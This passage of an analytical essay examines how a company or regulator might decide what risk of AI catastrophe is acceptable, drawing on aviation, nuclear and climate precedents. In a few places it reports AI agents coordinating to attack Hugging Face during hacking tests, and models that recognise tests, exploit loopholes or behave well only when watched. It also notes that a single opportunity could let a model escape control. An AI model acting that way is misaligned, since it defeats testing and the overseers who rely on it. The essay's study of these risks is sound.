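where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. The condition holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The choice is usually when to launch, and Bostrom's later models allow the risk to fall while people wait. Long delays make sense mainly when the initial risk is very high and safety research makes steady but fairly slow progress. If progress is fast, a short wait is enough, and if there is hardly any, waiting achieves little. He expects especially fast progress once researchers can study the finished system, so he favours moving quickly until then and pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

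He assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, which gives the average of 40 years. About 1.2% would then die during a six-month delay and miss their 1,400 years, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 1.2 percentage points. This threshold is close to the 1% in the original case and far above one in eight million.

But a constant death rate exaggerates the harm of a short delay. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of humanity a year, because many people are still young. At that rate, the break-even reduction in risk falls to about 0.4 percentage points, and the company should wait even if testing lowers the risk only from 3% to 2.5%. The argument also applies only to a system that would deliver such long lives, which an ordinary frontier model worth $20 billion a year would not.

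Bostrom finds that old, sick and poor people would generally gain from an earlier launch, so giving their interests extra weight shortens the best delay. Discounting the future lengthens the delay unless life after the launch would be much better than life now. He also lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as driving research into secret military projects. He says his models do not by themselves support any policy.

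The most obvious objection is that he leaves out everyone not yet born. In a foreword to the version on the forum LessWrong, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to analyse their interests too but left this out because of length. Under his 97% limit, people now alive could accept a 90% chance of ending human history to extend their own lives.

People now alive might not want that either. In the discussion of the post, one reader objects that they also want their children to thrive and the world not to end. Bostrom replies that he would not endorse his narrow standpoint all things considered, but thinks it is worth examining as part of a broader view. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances, although at 58 he might gain from earlier life extension.

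Another objection is that an average doesn't show who gains and who loses. If superintelligence were certain to kill 96% of people and give the others 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56. Someone might accept those odds for themselves and still think it monstrous to impose that outcome on everyone.

### When the worst outcomes dominate the average

All these calculations put some limit on the harm. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued, in work on climate change, that an analyst may be unable to set one. If the probability of an outcome falls too slowly as its harm grows, the expected harm has no upper limit. Statisticians call such a probability distribution fat-tailed.

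Suppose there is a 1% chance of a $1 trillion harm, a 0.1% chance of a $10 trillion harm, a 0.01% chance of a $100 trillion harm, and so on. Each possibility adds $10 billion to the expected harm, so the total grows without limit. If each harm were instead 100 times less likely than the one before, the possibilities would add $10 billion, $1 billion, $0.1 billion and so on, and the total would never exceed about $11.1 billion. Past data can't easily distinguish the two patterns, because they differ most in the probabilities of events that have never happened.

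William Nordhaus, another economist, replied that the result also requires people to be willing to give up almost everything to avoid a tiny chance of ruin. Many common utility functions imply this willingness, including Jones's when *γ* is 1 or more, because utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Jones avoids the problem by giving death a utility of zero. People accept tiny risks of death for modest benefits every time they drive, so they do not act as if ruin were infinitely bad.

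Nordhaus's reply removes the infinity, but the worst outcomes can still dominate. If extinction, at $80 quadrillion, is the worst possible harm, the slowly falling series has five steps below it, which together add $50 billion. The company would still have to consider outcomes far worse than the one it set out to study. A lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) concedes that such unknown probabilities make expected value harder to apply, but warns that without cost-benefit analysis governments would have no disciplined way to consider extinction.

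### Harms that resist a price

Some people object to pricing these harms at all, and one reason is that those at risk may not have consented. A worker who takes a dangerous job is at least paid for the risk. Waisman (2026), in *At Risk with No Benefit*, points out that environmental risks often fall on people who gain nothing from the activity, such as the neighbours of a factory. Someone in a country where the hypothetical company doesn't sell its model would be in the same position, and a price inferred from American wages doesn't show what that person would accept.

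A stronger objection is that if people have a right not to be killed for somebody else's convenience, adding up small conveniences for millions of customers cannot justify killing them. But an absolute right against any risk would also forbid power stations and lorries, which endanger people who never agreed to it. Delaying AI development can't get everyone's consent either, since a patient waiting for a cure may object. Anyone who relies on rights or consent therefore still has to explain which risks are small enough, or shared fairly enough, to impose.

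Standard cost-benefit analysis also ignores who gains and who loses. As the EPA explains, a policy passes if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. An analyst can correct for inequality by giving a poorer person's dollar more weight. If utility rises with the logarithm of income, a $10 billion loss in workers' wages outweighs a $30 billion gain to the model's owners and customers when the workers earn less than a third of what the owners and customers earn. Agencies already make one such correction by using the same value of a statistical life for rich and poor, although richer people would pay more for safety.

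Concentration of power is perhaps the hardest harm to price. If a few people used AI to take permanent control of a government, they might kill nobody and even make the economy grow. But citizens would lose the ability to remove their rulers and correct later mistakes. A survey could ask citizens what they would pay to avoid this, but many would refuse to answer, and the other answers would depend on how much money each person had.

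The best argument for still putting a price on harms is that a harm without one often counts as zero in the final total. A price also forces officials to treat similar risks alike and lets others challenge their choice. The danger is that a company will treat the price as a fee and conclude that it may impose any harm as long as the benefits exceed the price.

The company can avoid putting a price on self-government by working backwards from the cost of waiting. Suppose six months of testing would cost $10 billion and lower the chance of a permanent seizure of power in the United States by 0.1 percentage points, with no other effects. Waiting would be worthwhile if avoiding that outcome were worth at least $10 trillion, or about $30,000 to each American. Many people who could not put a dollar value on self-government would readily say it is worth more than $30,000 to them.

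## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

The calculation so far ranks the company's options but doesn't show whether the best one is acceptable. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.6%, releasing the model now is better than waiting, although the expected toll is 600 deaths. A risk acceptance criterion can rule out even the best option. A company that had promised never to accept more than a 0.1% chance of killing 100,000 people would have to make this model safer or abandon it.

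### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits how often failures may happen in airliners, based on how much harm they would do. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a failure that causes passengers some discomfort may happen about once in 1,000 flight hours. A catastrophic failure, which kills at least two people and usually destroys the aircraft, may happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. As a rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe.

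Regulators derived the figure from accident records. *AMJ 25.1309*, an older European guide for aircraft makers, starts from about one serious accident in a million flight hours and attributes roughly 10% of those accidents to the aircraft's own systems, or one in 10 million hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that if 100 different failures could each cause a fatal accident, each may have a hundredth of that total, or one in a billion hours. At that limit, a fleet that flew 10 million hours a year could still expect about one accident a year from all 100 causes together.

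Aircraft makers can meet such a strict limit because they can install spares and measure how often parts fail. If two independent instruments each fail once in 30,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But the FAA treats its figures as guidelines and generally doesn't accept a calculation alone, because the inputs are uncertain. Engineers must also look for a single cause, such as a fire, that could disable both instruments.

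American nuclear regulators worked without an official numerical limit on risk for about three decades. Instead, they made pessimistic assumptions about accidents and required several layers of protection, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. Nobody had a method for calculating the risk of a whole reactor until 1975.

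After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, expert advisers to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed limits on the risk from nuclear plants, based partly on a comparison with coal. They estimated that pollution from a coal plant would kill 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, a little more than a large reactor generates in a year. They proposed that a nuclear plant should cause at most 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same amount of electricity, and preferably fewer than two.

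The commission adopted its final policy in 1986. Its goal for core damage is a chance of one in 10,000 per reactor per year, or about one damaged core a century among 100 reactors. An NRC staff paper describes the goals as a guide for general rules, not for decisions on individual licences, though in 1996 the advisers recommended using them for individual plants too.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects limits from several other regulators. The table lists them alongside the American ones.

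| Who sets the limit | What it covers | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| FAA | Each catastrophic failure in an airliner | 1 in 1 billion per flight hour |
| NRC | Damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| UK nuclear regulator | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year; broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million |
| UK Health and Safety Commission | 1,000 deaths from transporting dangerous substances | 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable; 1 in 1 million is acceptable |
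| Swiss Federal Office for the Environment | 1,000 deaths from fixed installations and tunnels | 1 in 1 billion a year is unacceptable; 1 in 100 billion is acceptable |

British and Swiss officials differ by a factor of 100,000 in how much risk they accept of an accident that kills 1,000 people. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, and that few carried out a systematic cost-benefit analysis. The wide use of a limit is therefore weak evidence that it is the right one.

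The hypothetical release would exceed even the lenient British limit. If its 3% risk falls within one year, the catastrophe is 30,000 times as likely as British officials accept for an accident that kills a hundredth as many people.

Yet the release could pass a limit on the risk to each individual. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces the distinction between risk to society and risk to a person to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis. Many regulators limit a person's risk of death from an activity to one in a million a year. If the victims could be anywhere in the world, a 3% chance of 100,000 deaths gives each of eight billion people a risk of about one in 2.7 million, which is below that limit. A company that could choose its own criterion would therefore prefer the limit on individual risk.

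### As low as reasonably practicable

Many industries use two limits on risk. An activity is not allowed if its risk is above the upper limit, whatever it would cost to make it safer, and it needs no further safety measures if its risk is below the lower one. Between the limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", a rule that originated in a British law of 1974. The operator can refuse a safety measure only if its cost is "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit.

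This rule favours safety more than an expected-value calculation does. Suppose six months of testing would cost $10 billion and lower the chance of catastrophe from 3% to 2.5%, preventing $5 billion of expected harm. A company following expected value should release now. But a cost of twice the benefit is arguably not grossly disproportionate. If the regulator set the limit at three times the benefit, the company would have to wait. Testing would then justify the delay if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.33 percentage points, compared with one point under expected value.

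Critics complain that the rule is vague and can stifle innovation. In 1980, the American nuclear advisers tried to make their version precise by proposing that operators spend up to $1 million to prevent each delayed cancer death and up to $5 million to prevent each early death.

### Proposed limits for AI

In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses nuclear power to set a limit on the risk from AI. If people accept a one-in-ten-million chance of a meltdown each year, he reasons, the acceptable chance of human extinction must lie between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous.

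His starting figure is much stricter than the NRC's goal for core damage, which is one in 10,000. If he had started from that goal, the same reasoning would have given a limit between one in 100,000 and one in a million. On the other hand, his limit for extinction is only 10 to 100 times stricter than the one for a meltdown, and most people would consider extinction far more than 100 times as bad.

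*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) shows how a company could state its limit for a smaller harm, using the example of at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The figure is only illustrative, and the paper recommends that developers consult the public before choosing a real limit.

A usable limit must also specify which harms count, over what period, and when a model counts as having caused them. Koessler and colleagues point out that a limit covering one year could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that different evaluators with the same resources should agree on whether a model has crossed the limit.

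AI would currently fail that test, because experts' estimates of its risks differ by orders of magnitude. Nobody can show that a powerful model's risk is below one in 100 million, so Russell's limit would in practice ban such models. He might accept that, since he signed the October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. But the case for a ban then depends on who has to prove that a model is safe or dangerous, and the exact limit hardly matters.

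A looser limit gives companies a reason to produce low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each step towards a biological attack, so that no single assessor controls the overall estimate.

### What capability thresholds leave out

Companies mostly avoid these difficulties by using capability thresholds, which don't require them to estimate a probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance. The company had promised to bring risks to an "acceptable" level without defining "acceptable". The paper argues that the company will have to apply some risk tolerance anyway, so it should state what that tolerance is.

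An AI model's capabilities are only one factor in estimating its risk. The hypothetical company reached its 3% estimate by assuming a 30% chance that some group would try to kill 100,000 people. If that chance were 3%, the estimate would fall to 0.3%, but the AI model would have the same abilities and cross the same threshold. Some harms, such as violations of people's rights, may not show up in a capability test.

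Koessler and colleagues recommend using a limit on risk to help set the capability threshold. Suppose the company will accept a 1% chance of the catastrophe. With the rest of its risk model unchanged, the group's chance of making a working weapon would have to fall from 40% to about 13%. The company would therefore set its threshold at the level of model ability that gives a group that chance. The threshold's accuracy would depend on the other estimates. If the chance that a group tries were really 60%, a model just below the threshold would carry a 2% risk.

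Aviation regulation also does without probabilities in some cases. The FAA cannot calculate the probability of an emergency evacuation because too many things can lead to one, so it exempts equipment such as escape slides from its numerical limits and requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. Capability thresholds that trigger specific safeguards work similarly, except that AI companies choose their own thresholds, whereas the FAA chooses the requirements for aircraft.

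Ziosi and colleagues found that companies also apply their risk thresholds inconsistently, so outsiders struggle to compare their decisions. Many companies leave out the safety margin that the EU's code calls for. Suppose a company considers a score of 60% on a hacking test dangerous. If users could add 15 points after release by giving the model better tools, the company should act at 45%.

Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems in AI risk management into three types because each needs a different response:

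- Scientists or engineers lack consensus, for instance on how to build a sufficiently complete risk model.
- AI fits poorly with established risk management, which makes it hard to tie acceptance criteria to actual harms.
- People broadly agree on what to do but implement it badly, as with the inconsistent use of thresholds.

They list seven problems in setting criteria, accepting risks and deciding on deployment, and attribute none of them to a lack of scientific consensus. This suggests that better science alone will not settle how much risk to accept.

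### Adding up risks

A small risk per release can become a large one across an industry. Suppose ten developers each release four models a year, and each release carries an independent 0.1% chance of the catastrophe. The chance that all 40 releases are safe is 0.999⁴⁰, or 96.1%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 3.9% a year. Over ten years it is 33%.

All of these releases would pass an expected-value test, since each has an expected harm of $1 billion and, if it resembles the hypothetical model, a benefit of $20 billion a year. Someone who finds a one-in-three chance of a catastrophe each decade unacceptable therefore needs a limit on the total risk. To keep that total at 0.1% a year, each of the 40 releases could have a risk of only about one in 40,000. If companies released twice as many models, the risk allowed for each would halve.

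Aviation regulators start with a total acceptable risk and divide it among the possible failures. US regulators of rocket launches once set separate risk limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast, then replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three. AI companies instead each set limits for their own models, and nobody is responsible for the combined risk.

The 3.9% figure depends on the releases being independent. If all 40 models shared a flaw that would cause either one catastrophe or none, the yearly risk could be as low as 0.1%. It could also be higher than 3.9% if the models are more dangerous together than when assessed separately.

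Comparing each model only with the last one can hide how much total risk has grown. European transport regulators require a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones. AI companies often measure the increase in risk from a moving baseline, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than its predecessor, the risk could be nearly seven times as high after 20 releases.

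A company also has to add up each model's risks. Suppose it allows a 0.1% chance of catastrophe in each of four areas. A model with a 0.09% chance in every area would pass with a total risk of about 0.36%, while a model with a 0.12% chance in one area and 0.01% in each of the other three would fail with a total of 0.15%.

The harms in that example are at least the same size. Ziosi and colleagues find no agreed way to combine deaths, financial losses, discrimination and the erosion of trust, and most companies don't attempt it in their frameworks. Established risk management sometimes allows a larger risk in one place if a smaller risk elsewhere offsets it. That may be reasonable for two kinds of engine failure, but many people would object if a company said a model's increased discrimination was acceptable because the model gave hackers less help.

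### Safety cases

In a safety case, a developer sets out step by step why its system is safe enough for a particular use, and backs each claim with evidence. The hypothetical company might start its safety case by claiming that offering the model through its website for a year carries less than a 0.1% chance of the catastrophe. To support this, the company would argue that criminals can't get substantial help from the model, that nobody can steal the model's weights, and that the model won't act against its instructions. Refusal rates and tests of the filters would be evidence for the claim about criminals.

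Gaps are easier to find in a written argument than in a list of results. For example, a reviewer can ask how a refusal rate of 91.5% supports the claim when an attacker may try ten times. The argument holds only for the setting it was written for. If the company wanted to publish the weights, it would need a new safety case, because users could then remove the filters.

Ziosi and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have used safety cases for particular risks, while some researchers want them to cover the overall risk of catastrophe. But engineers developed safety cases for mature technologies, and the method works less well when hazards are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that it is still unclear which hazards a safety case for frontier AI should include and who should decide.

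A safety case also cannot rule out a hazard that nobody has thought of. Before July 2026, OpenAI could have argued that its hacking tests were safe partly because each agent worked alone. The agents then found a way to work together and attacked Hugging Face. A well-written safety case might have made people more confident that the agents would keep working alone.

A company can allow for such surprises by leaving a margin below its limit and releasing the model to a few users first. It can also treat its own lack of understanding as evidence. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that discovering that one cannot understand a highly advanced system may be useful. If the company can't explain why its model behaved well in tests, it has less reason to expect the same behaviour after release.

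Barrett and colleagues also found that frontier developers don't give customers safety cases for their models. A hospital that builds a diagnostic tool on such a model therefore has to argue that the tool is safe without having a safety case for its most important component.

### Who should set the limit

In aviation and nuclear power, government agencies set the limits and companies have to show that they meet them. Most AI developers do both themselves. They know their models best, but they profit from loose limits while other people bear much of the risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* argues that because society has never agreed on a limit for AI, developers can use safety engineering terms to make claims that nobody can verify.

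Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set limits on risk, and want companies to experiment with limits in the meantime. Regulators also have access to intelligence about attackers that companies lack. In September, US Representative Ro Khanna (2026) posted a plan calling for a federal agency like those for nuclear power and aircraft, with criminal penalties for releasing an uncertified model. The agency would still need to decide how safe a model must be to be certified.

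Regulators may take too long to decide how much risk from AI is acceptable. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took seven years after Three Mile Island to set its safety goals, even though it already had a method for calculating a reactor's risk. Several generations of AI models could appear in that time. But nuclear regulators had already licensed reactors for years without a numerical risk goal, by assuming the worst accident would happen and requiring layers of protection. AI regulators could start the same way, though they would find it harder to identify the worst accident.

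*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that neither engineers nor companies should choose acceptable failure rates. It proposes a structured public debate, and standards bodies would then turn the results into technical requirements. In 1980, the nuclear advisers similarly treated the choice of safety criteria as mainly a social and political task. NDTV reported that Russell asked governments at an AI summit to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence.

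These roles can be combined. A legislature could set a limit on the total yearly risk after public debate, a regulator could divide it among releases, and each company would have to show that its model stayed within its share. If the limit were 0.1%, split equally among 40 releases a year, the hypothetical company would have to cut its 3% risk 1,200-fold. Six months of testing that halved the risk would leave it 600 times too high. If the legislature instead allowed each of the 40 releases a 1.5% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 45% a year.

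## Deciding when the estimates do not settle the matter

A limit on total risk is useful only if somebody can estimate how much risk each release adds. The hypothetical company's three experts thought that six months of testing would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.01, 1 and 20 percentage points. Analysts call this deep uncertainty, which RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines as a lack of knowledge or agreement about how a system works, how probable the outcomes are, or how to value them. Any one of these is enough, and all three apply to AI. LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about whether countermeasures can keep up with AI, forecasters disagree about the chance of extinction, and economists disagree about how much risk great wealth would justify.

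Deep uncertainty doesn't always prevent a decision. If every credible estimate of the avertable risk were between 2% and 10%, the company could decide to wait without choosing among them, because they would all exceed the 1% break-even point. It needs another way to decide only when the estimates fall on both sides of 1%.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments face the same problem on a larger scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments can act too early or wait too long, because AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly.

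Governments have made both mistakes. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of a 1992 US law on home taping, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points to the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calls for "evidence-based" policy helped to delay regulation and protect industry. Casper et al. think the first AI regulations should aim to produce evidence.

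David Collingridge described a similar bind in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. People can't easily predict a technology's effects until it has been developed and widely used, and by then it is hard to change. Before release, the hypothetical company can still change anything about its model, but it has only test results to guide its decisions. A year after release, it would know how people use the model, but hospitals and businesses might depend on it. If the company had published the weights, it couldn't withdraw them.

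### Three rules applied to one decision

A table can set out the company's choice, in billions of dollars relative to waiting six months without a catastrophe. If the model is safe, releasing it now gains $10 billion. If testing would have averted a catastrophe, releasing it now gains $10 billion but causes $1,000 billion of harm.

| What turns out to be true | Release now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| The model is safe | +10 | 0 |
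| Testing would avert a catastrophe | −990 | 0 |

Calculating an expected value requires a probability. Releasing now is worth $9 billion more than waiting if the chance that testing would avert a catastrophe is 0.1%, but $40 billion less if the chance is 5%.

The other two rules need no probability. Under the maximin rule, the company chooses the option with the best worst case. The worst result of releasing is −990 and the worst result of waiting is 0, so the company should wait. Under the minimax regret rule, it chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret. An option's regret is how far its result falls short of the best option's result in the same circumstances. The maximum regret is 10 for waiting, if the model is safe, and 990 for releasing, if it is not, so the company should again wait.

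Climate economists use both rules. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes maximin as often too conservative, because it considers only the worst case. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses minimax regret to compare 100 candidate policies, each the best under a different model of the climate and the economy.

Both rules depend heavily on which possibilities the company includes. Suppose a careless rival will abandon its model if the company releases first, but will otherwise cause a catastrophe costing $1,500 billion. Or suppose testing fails and the company's own model causes the catastrophe either way.

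| Possibility added to the table | Release now | Wait | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | Wait | Wait |
| A careless rival causes a catastrophe if the company waits | +10 | −1,500 | Release | Release |
| Testing fails to prevent the catastrophe | −990 | −1,000 | Release | Wait |

When the careless rival is included, waiting has the worse worst-case outcome and the higher maximum regret, at 1,510. Releasing now is therefore the better choice under both cautious rules, even if the chance of such a rival is only one in a million. Under expected value, however, the choice depends on that chance. If testing has a 5% chance of averting a catastrophe, releasing now is justified only if the chance of the careless rival exceeds about 2.7%.

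People who want to release the model and people who want to hold it back can therefore both claim to be taking precautions, as long as each side chooses which disasters to consider. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would count only realistic threats. That is sensible, but deciding whether a threat is realistic means judging its probability, which these rules were supposed to make unnecessary. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that people can always assign probabilities, and that every rule for deciding without them is terrible.

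Maximin has a more limited use. John Rawls, the philosopher who made it famous, thought it suited cases in which the probabilities are unknown, the worst outcome is intolerable and people care little about what they give up to avoid it. The company's decision may not meet the last condition, since at $10 million per life, the $10 billion it would give up is worth as much as saving 1,000 lives. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* adds that avoiding one worst case can create new dangers or deprive society of potential "miracles", such as cures.

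### Keeping options open

A fourth rule is to prefer steps that the company can reverse, and to learn more before taking one it can't. Suppose the company considers it equally likely that the avertable risk is 0.1% or 5%. The average is 2.55%, so waiting six months is better than releasing now. But a one-month experiment would show which figure is right. If it is 5%, the company waits the full six months. If it is 0.1%, the company releases the model five months early, which brings $8.3 billion in benefits and $1 billion in expected harm. Deciding after the experiment is therefore worth about $3.7 billion more, on average, than committing to the full six months now.

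All of that gain comes from what the company learns from the experiment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. If the experiment can't distinguish a safe model from one that behaves well only when it is being tested, the company will know no more after a month than it does now.

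Waiting can also have irreversible effects. A patient who dies during the delay can't benefit from a later release, and a company that loses its lead may not regain it. The argument for waiting to keep options open is therefore strongest when the alternative is to publish the weights, and weaker when the company could still withdraw the model after release.

Winter and Bullock apply the rule to governments, which they think should avoid strict regulation for now but spend almost without limit on expertise, information and legal powers, so that officials can act competently if a serious danger appears. They argue that this would hardly slow innovation and would be worthwhile even with a 95% chance of wasting the money. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) of the research organisation RAND likewise want the United States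 to preserve its long-term options without trying to win the AI race or slow it.

The weakness of this approach is that it may be too slow. Winter and Bullock say that building the necessary institutions takes years, and they accept that preparation may not be enough if the danger is imminent. Amodei fears a serious attack by AI agents within six to 12 months.

### Releasing in stages

The company can also offer the model to selected users first. If this brings 30% of the benefit over the six months and only 10% of the avertable risk, the best choice depends on how large that risk would be in a full release.

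| Avertable risk in a full release | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.8% | Release to everyone |
| About 0.8% to 3% | Release to selected users |
| Above 3% | Wait |

A limited release is therefore best over much of the range where the company can't easily choose between releasing and waiting. If the avertable risk is 1.5%, a limited release is worth $1.5 billion more than waiting, while a full release is worth $5 billion less than waiting.

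These figures assume that the danger shrinks with the number of users. That is plausible for misuse if the company chooses its users well, but a single opportunity could be enough for a model to escape its developer's control. If a limited release carried half the avertable risk instead of a tenth, it would be worth $4.5 billion less than waiting.

Other developers also limit how long staged release can help. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricted access can give defenders time to prepare. But they point out that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so defenders have to use that time well.

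### Commitments triggered by evidence

People who disagree about a risk may still agree on what would change their minds. One director of the company might estimate the avertable risk at 0.1% and another at 5%, yet both might agree to withdraw the model if a user got past its filters and obtained working instructions for a weapon. Agreeing on this in advance also makes it harder for either to explain the evidence away later.

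The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes two versions of this approach. Some frameworks require specific precautions when new evidence of risk appears, while others require developers to provide evidence of safety before release. The difference matters most when the evidence is ambiguous, as it was when Anthropic tested its models' knowledge of biology. An ambiguous result would allow a release under the first kind of framework but block it under the second.

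A company can also abandon its commitment when keeping it would hurt its business. Quartz reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had cited a political climate that favoured competitiveness over precaution as one reason for retreating from its earlier pledge to halt development. A law or contract would be harder to abandon, but someone would still have to decide whether the evidence had met the condition.

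### Pausing and halting development

In the same month, Anthropic called for a way to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, an idea Amodei later developed into his pacing plan. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark compared the industry to a car with a gas pedal and no brake. A pause would give safety research and public institutions time to catch up, and having the option to pause would not oblige anyone to use it.

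Anthropic rejected pausing on its own because that would mainly change which company leads. It wanted several leading companies in different countries to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. Checking is difficult because "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos", and a company that secretly continued could take the lead.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed a much longer halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, until developers can build it safely. People could keep using existing AI. The draft agreement has these main rules:

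- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. The hypothetical model used 200 times as many.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.
- Governments prohibit research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement impossible to verify.

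Scher and colleagues argue that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, and that no other industry would be allowed to impose such a risk. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between only the United States and China might last a couple of years before another developer caught up.

A halt would be enormously expensive, but the possibility that it could increase the risk is probably a stronger objection. Suppose a halt cost the world $1 trillion a year for 20 years. If we value each of eight billion lives at $10 million, the halt would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in 4,000. Someone who believes the 10% estimate would readily accept that cost, provided the halt worked. But a halt that drove research into secret military laboratories might raise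 the chance of extinction by more than one in 4,000.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed treaty would mean giving up useful AI, create some opportunities for authoritarian control and risk leaking sensitive information, and that the political will for it does not exist. Winter and Bullock think such a treaty has no realistic chance in the near future and would oppose it even if it did. But the longer governments wait, the harder a halt may be to enforce, because better methods could let developers build dangerous models with fewer chips.

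### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, so officials don't have to decide in advance which precautions it should take. It works poorly for catastrophes because the damages could exceed everything the company owns.

Compulsory insurance could correct this. An insurer that covered the whole loss and priced it accurately would charge at least $30 billion if the release carried a 3% risk, and at least $15 billion if testing had halved that risk. Waiting for the tests would save the company $15 billion in premiums and cost it $2 billion in revenue. But the company earns $6 billion a year and couldn't afford either premium, so the requirement would block the release even after testing, although the model's benefits to the public in one year would exceed the expected harm.

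Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, makes the best case for a more modest scheme. AI companies would form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, which would set safety standards, inspect its members and pay for shared research. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, cites nuclear power as a precedent. In the 1970s, insurers with very little data estimated one serious incident in 400 reactor-years, which proved roughly right, whereas a government report had estimated one in 20,000.

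Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, think cybersecurity is the better comparison. Cyber insurers lacked reliable records of attacks, did not foresee the surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020, and often based premiums on a customer's revenue or industry instead of its precautions. A company that pays the same premium whether or not it tests for six more months has no financial reason to wait. Some insurers also supplied lawyers who discouraged investigators from recording what had gone wrong. Trout agrees that this happened but thinks disclosure laws can prevent it, and both sides favour California's reporting requirements.

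Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* suggests punitive damages for risks too large to insure. These would have to apply to smaller incidents that revealed a larger danger, because a company bankrupted by a catastrophe couldn't pay them.

### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society better able to withstand harm. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did, and that governments should prefer policies that help even if this forecast is wrong. Examples include protecting whistleblowers, building early warning systems and helping software developers find flaws before attackers do. Their 2026 essay adds screening synthetic DNA orders and testing the defences of hospitals and power grids.

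In the risk model of a weapon attack, suppose better screening of biological materials cut the chance that a group with the AI's help makes a working weapon from 40% to 20%. The overall risk would fall from 3% to 1.5%, as much as if testing had halved the chance of getting help. Screening would also protect people against attacks that use other companies' models. With screening in place, six months of testing would avert only another 0.75 percentage points, which is below the break-even, so the company should release now.

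However, the company can't make that decision until somebody has improved the screening. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have done little, because resilience requires many agencies to cooperate and spend money, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies.

The harder disagreement is about superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour releasing open models and encouraging competition, and they admit that these policies could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but argues that this does not make the technology normal. If the critic is right, DNA screening would still be useful, but releasing open models might be a mistake that can't be undone. Governments can therefore adopt most of the resilience programme without settling the dispute, and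 should be most careful about the parts they can't reverse.

### Recording the decision

Whichever rule the company uses, it should write down its reasons before it knows the result. A release with a 3% chance of catastrophe will avoid catastrophe 97% of the time, so a good outcome is weak evidence that the decision was sound. *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (2026) recommends judging such decisions by the premises and standards people stated beforehand.

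Suppose the company decides on a limited release. Its record might look like this:

| Entry | What the company writes |
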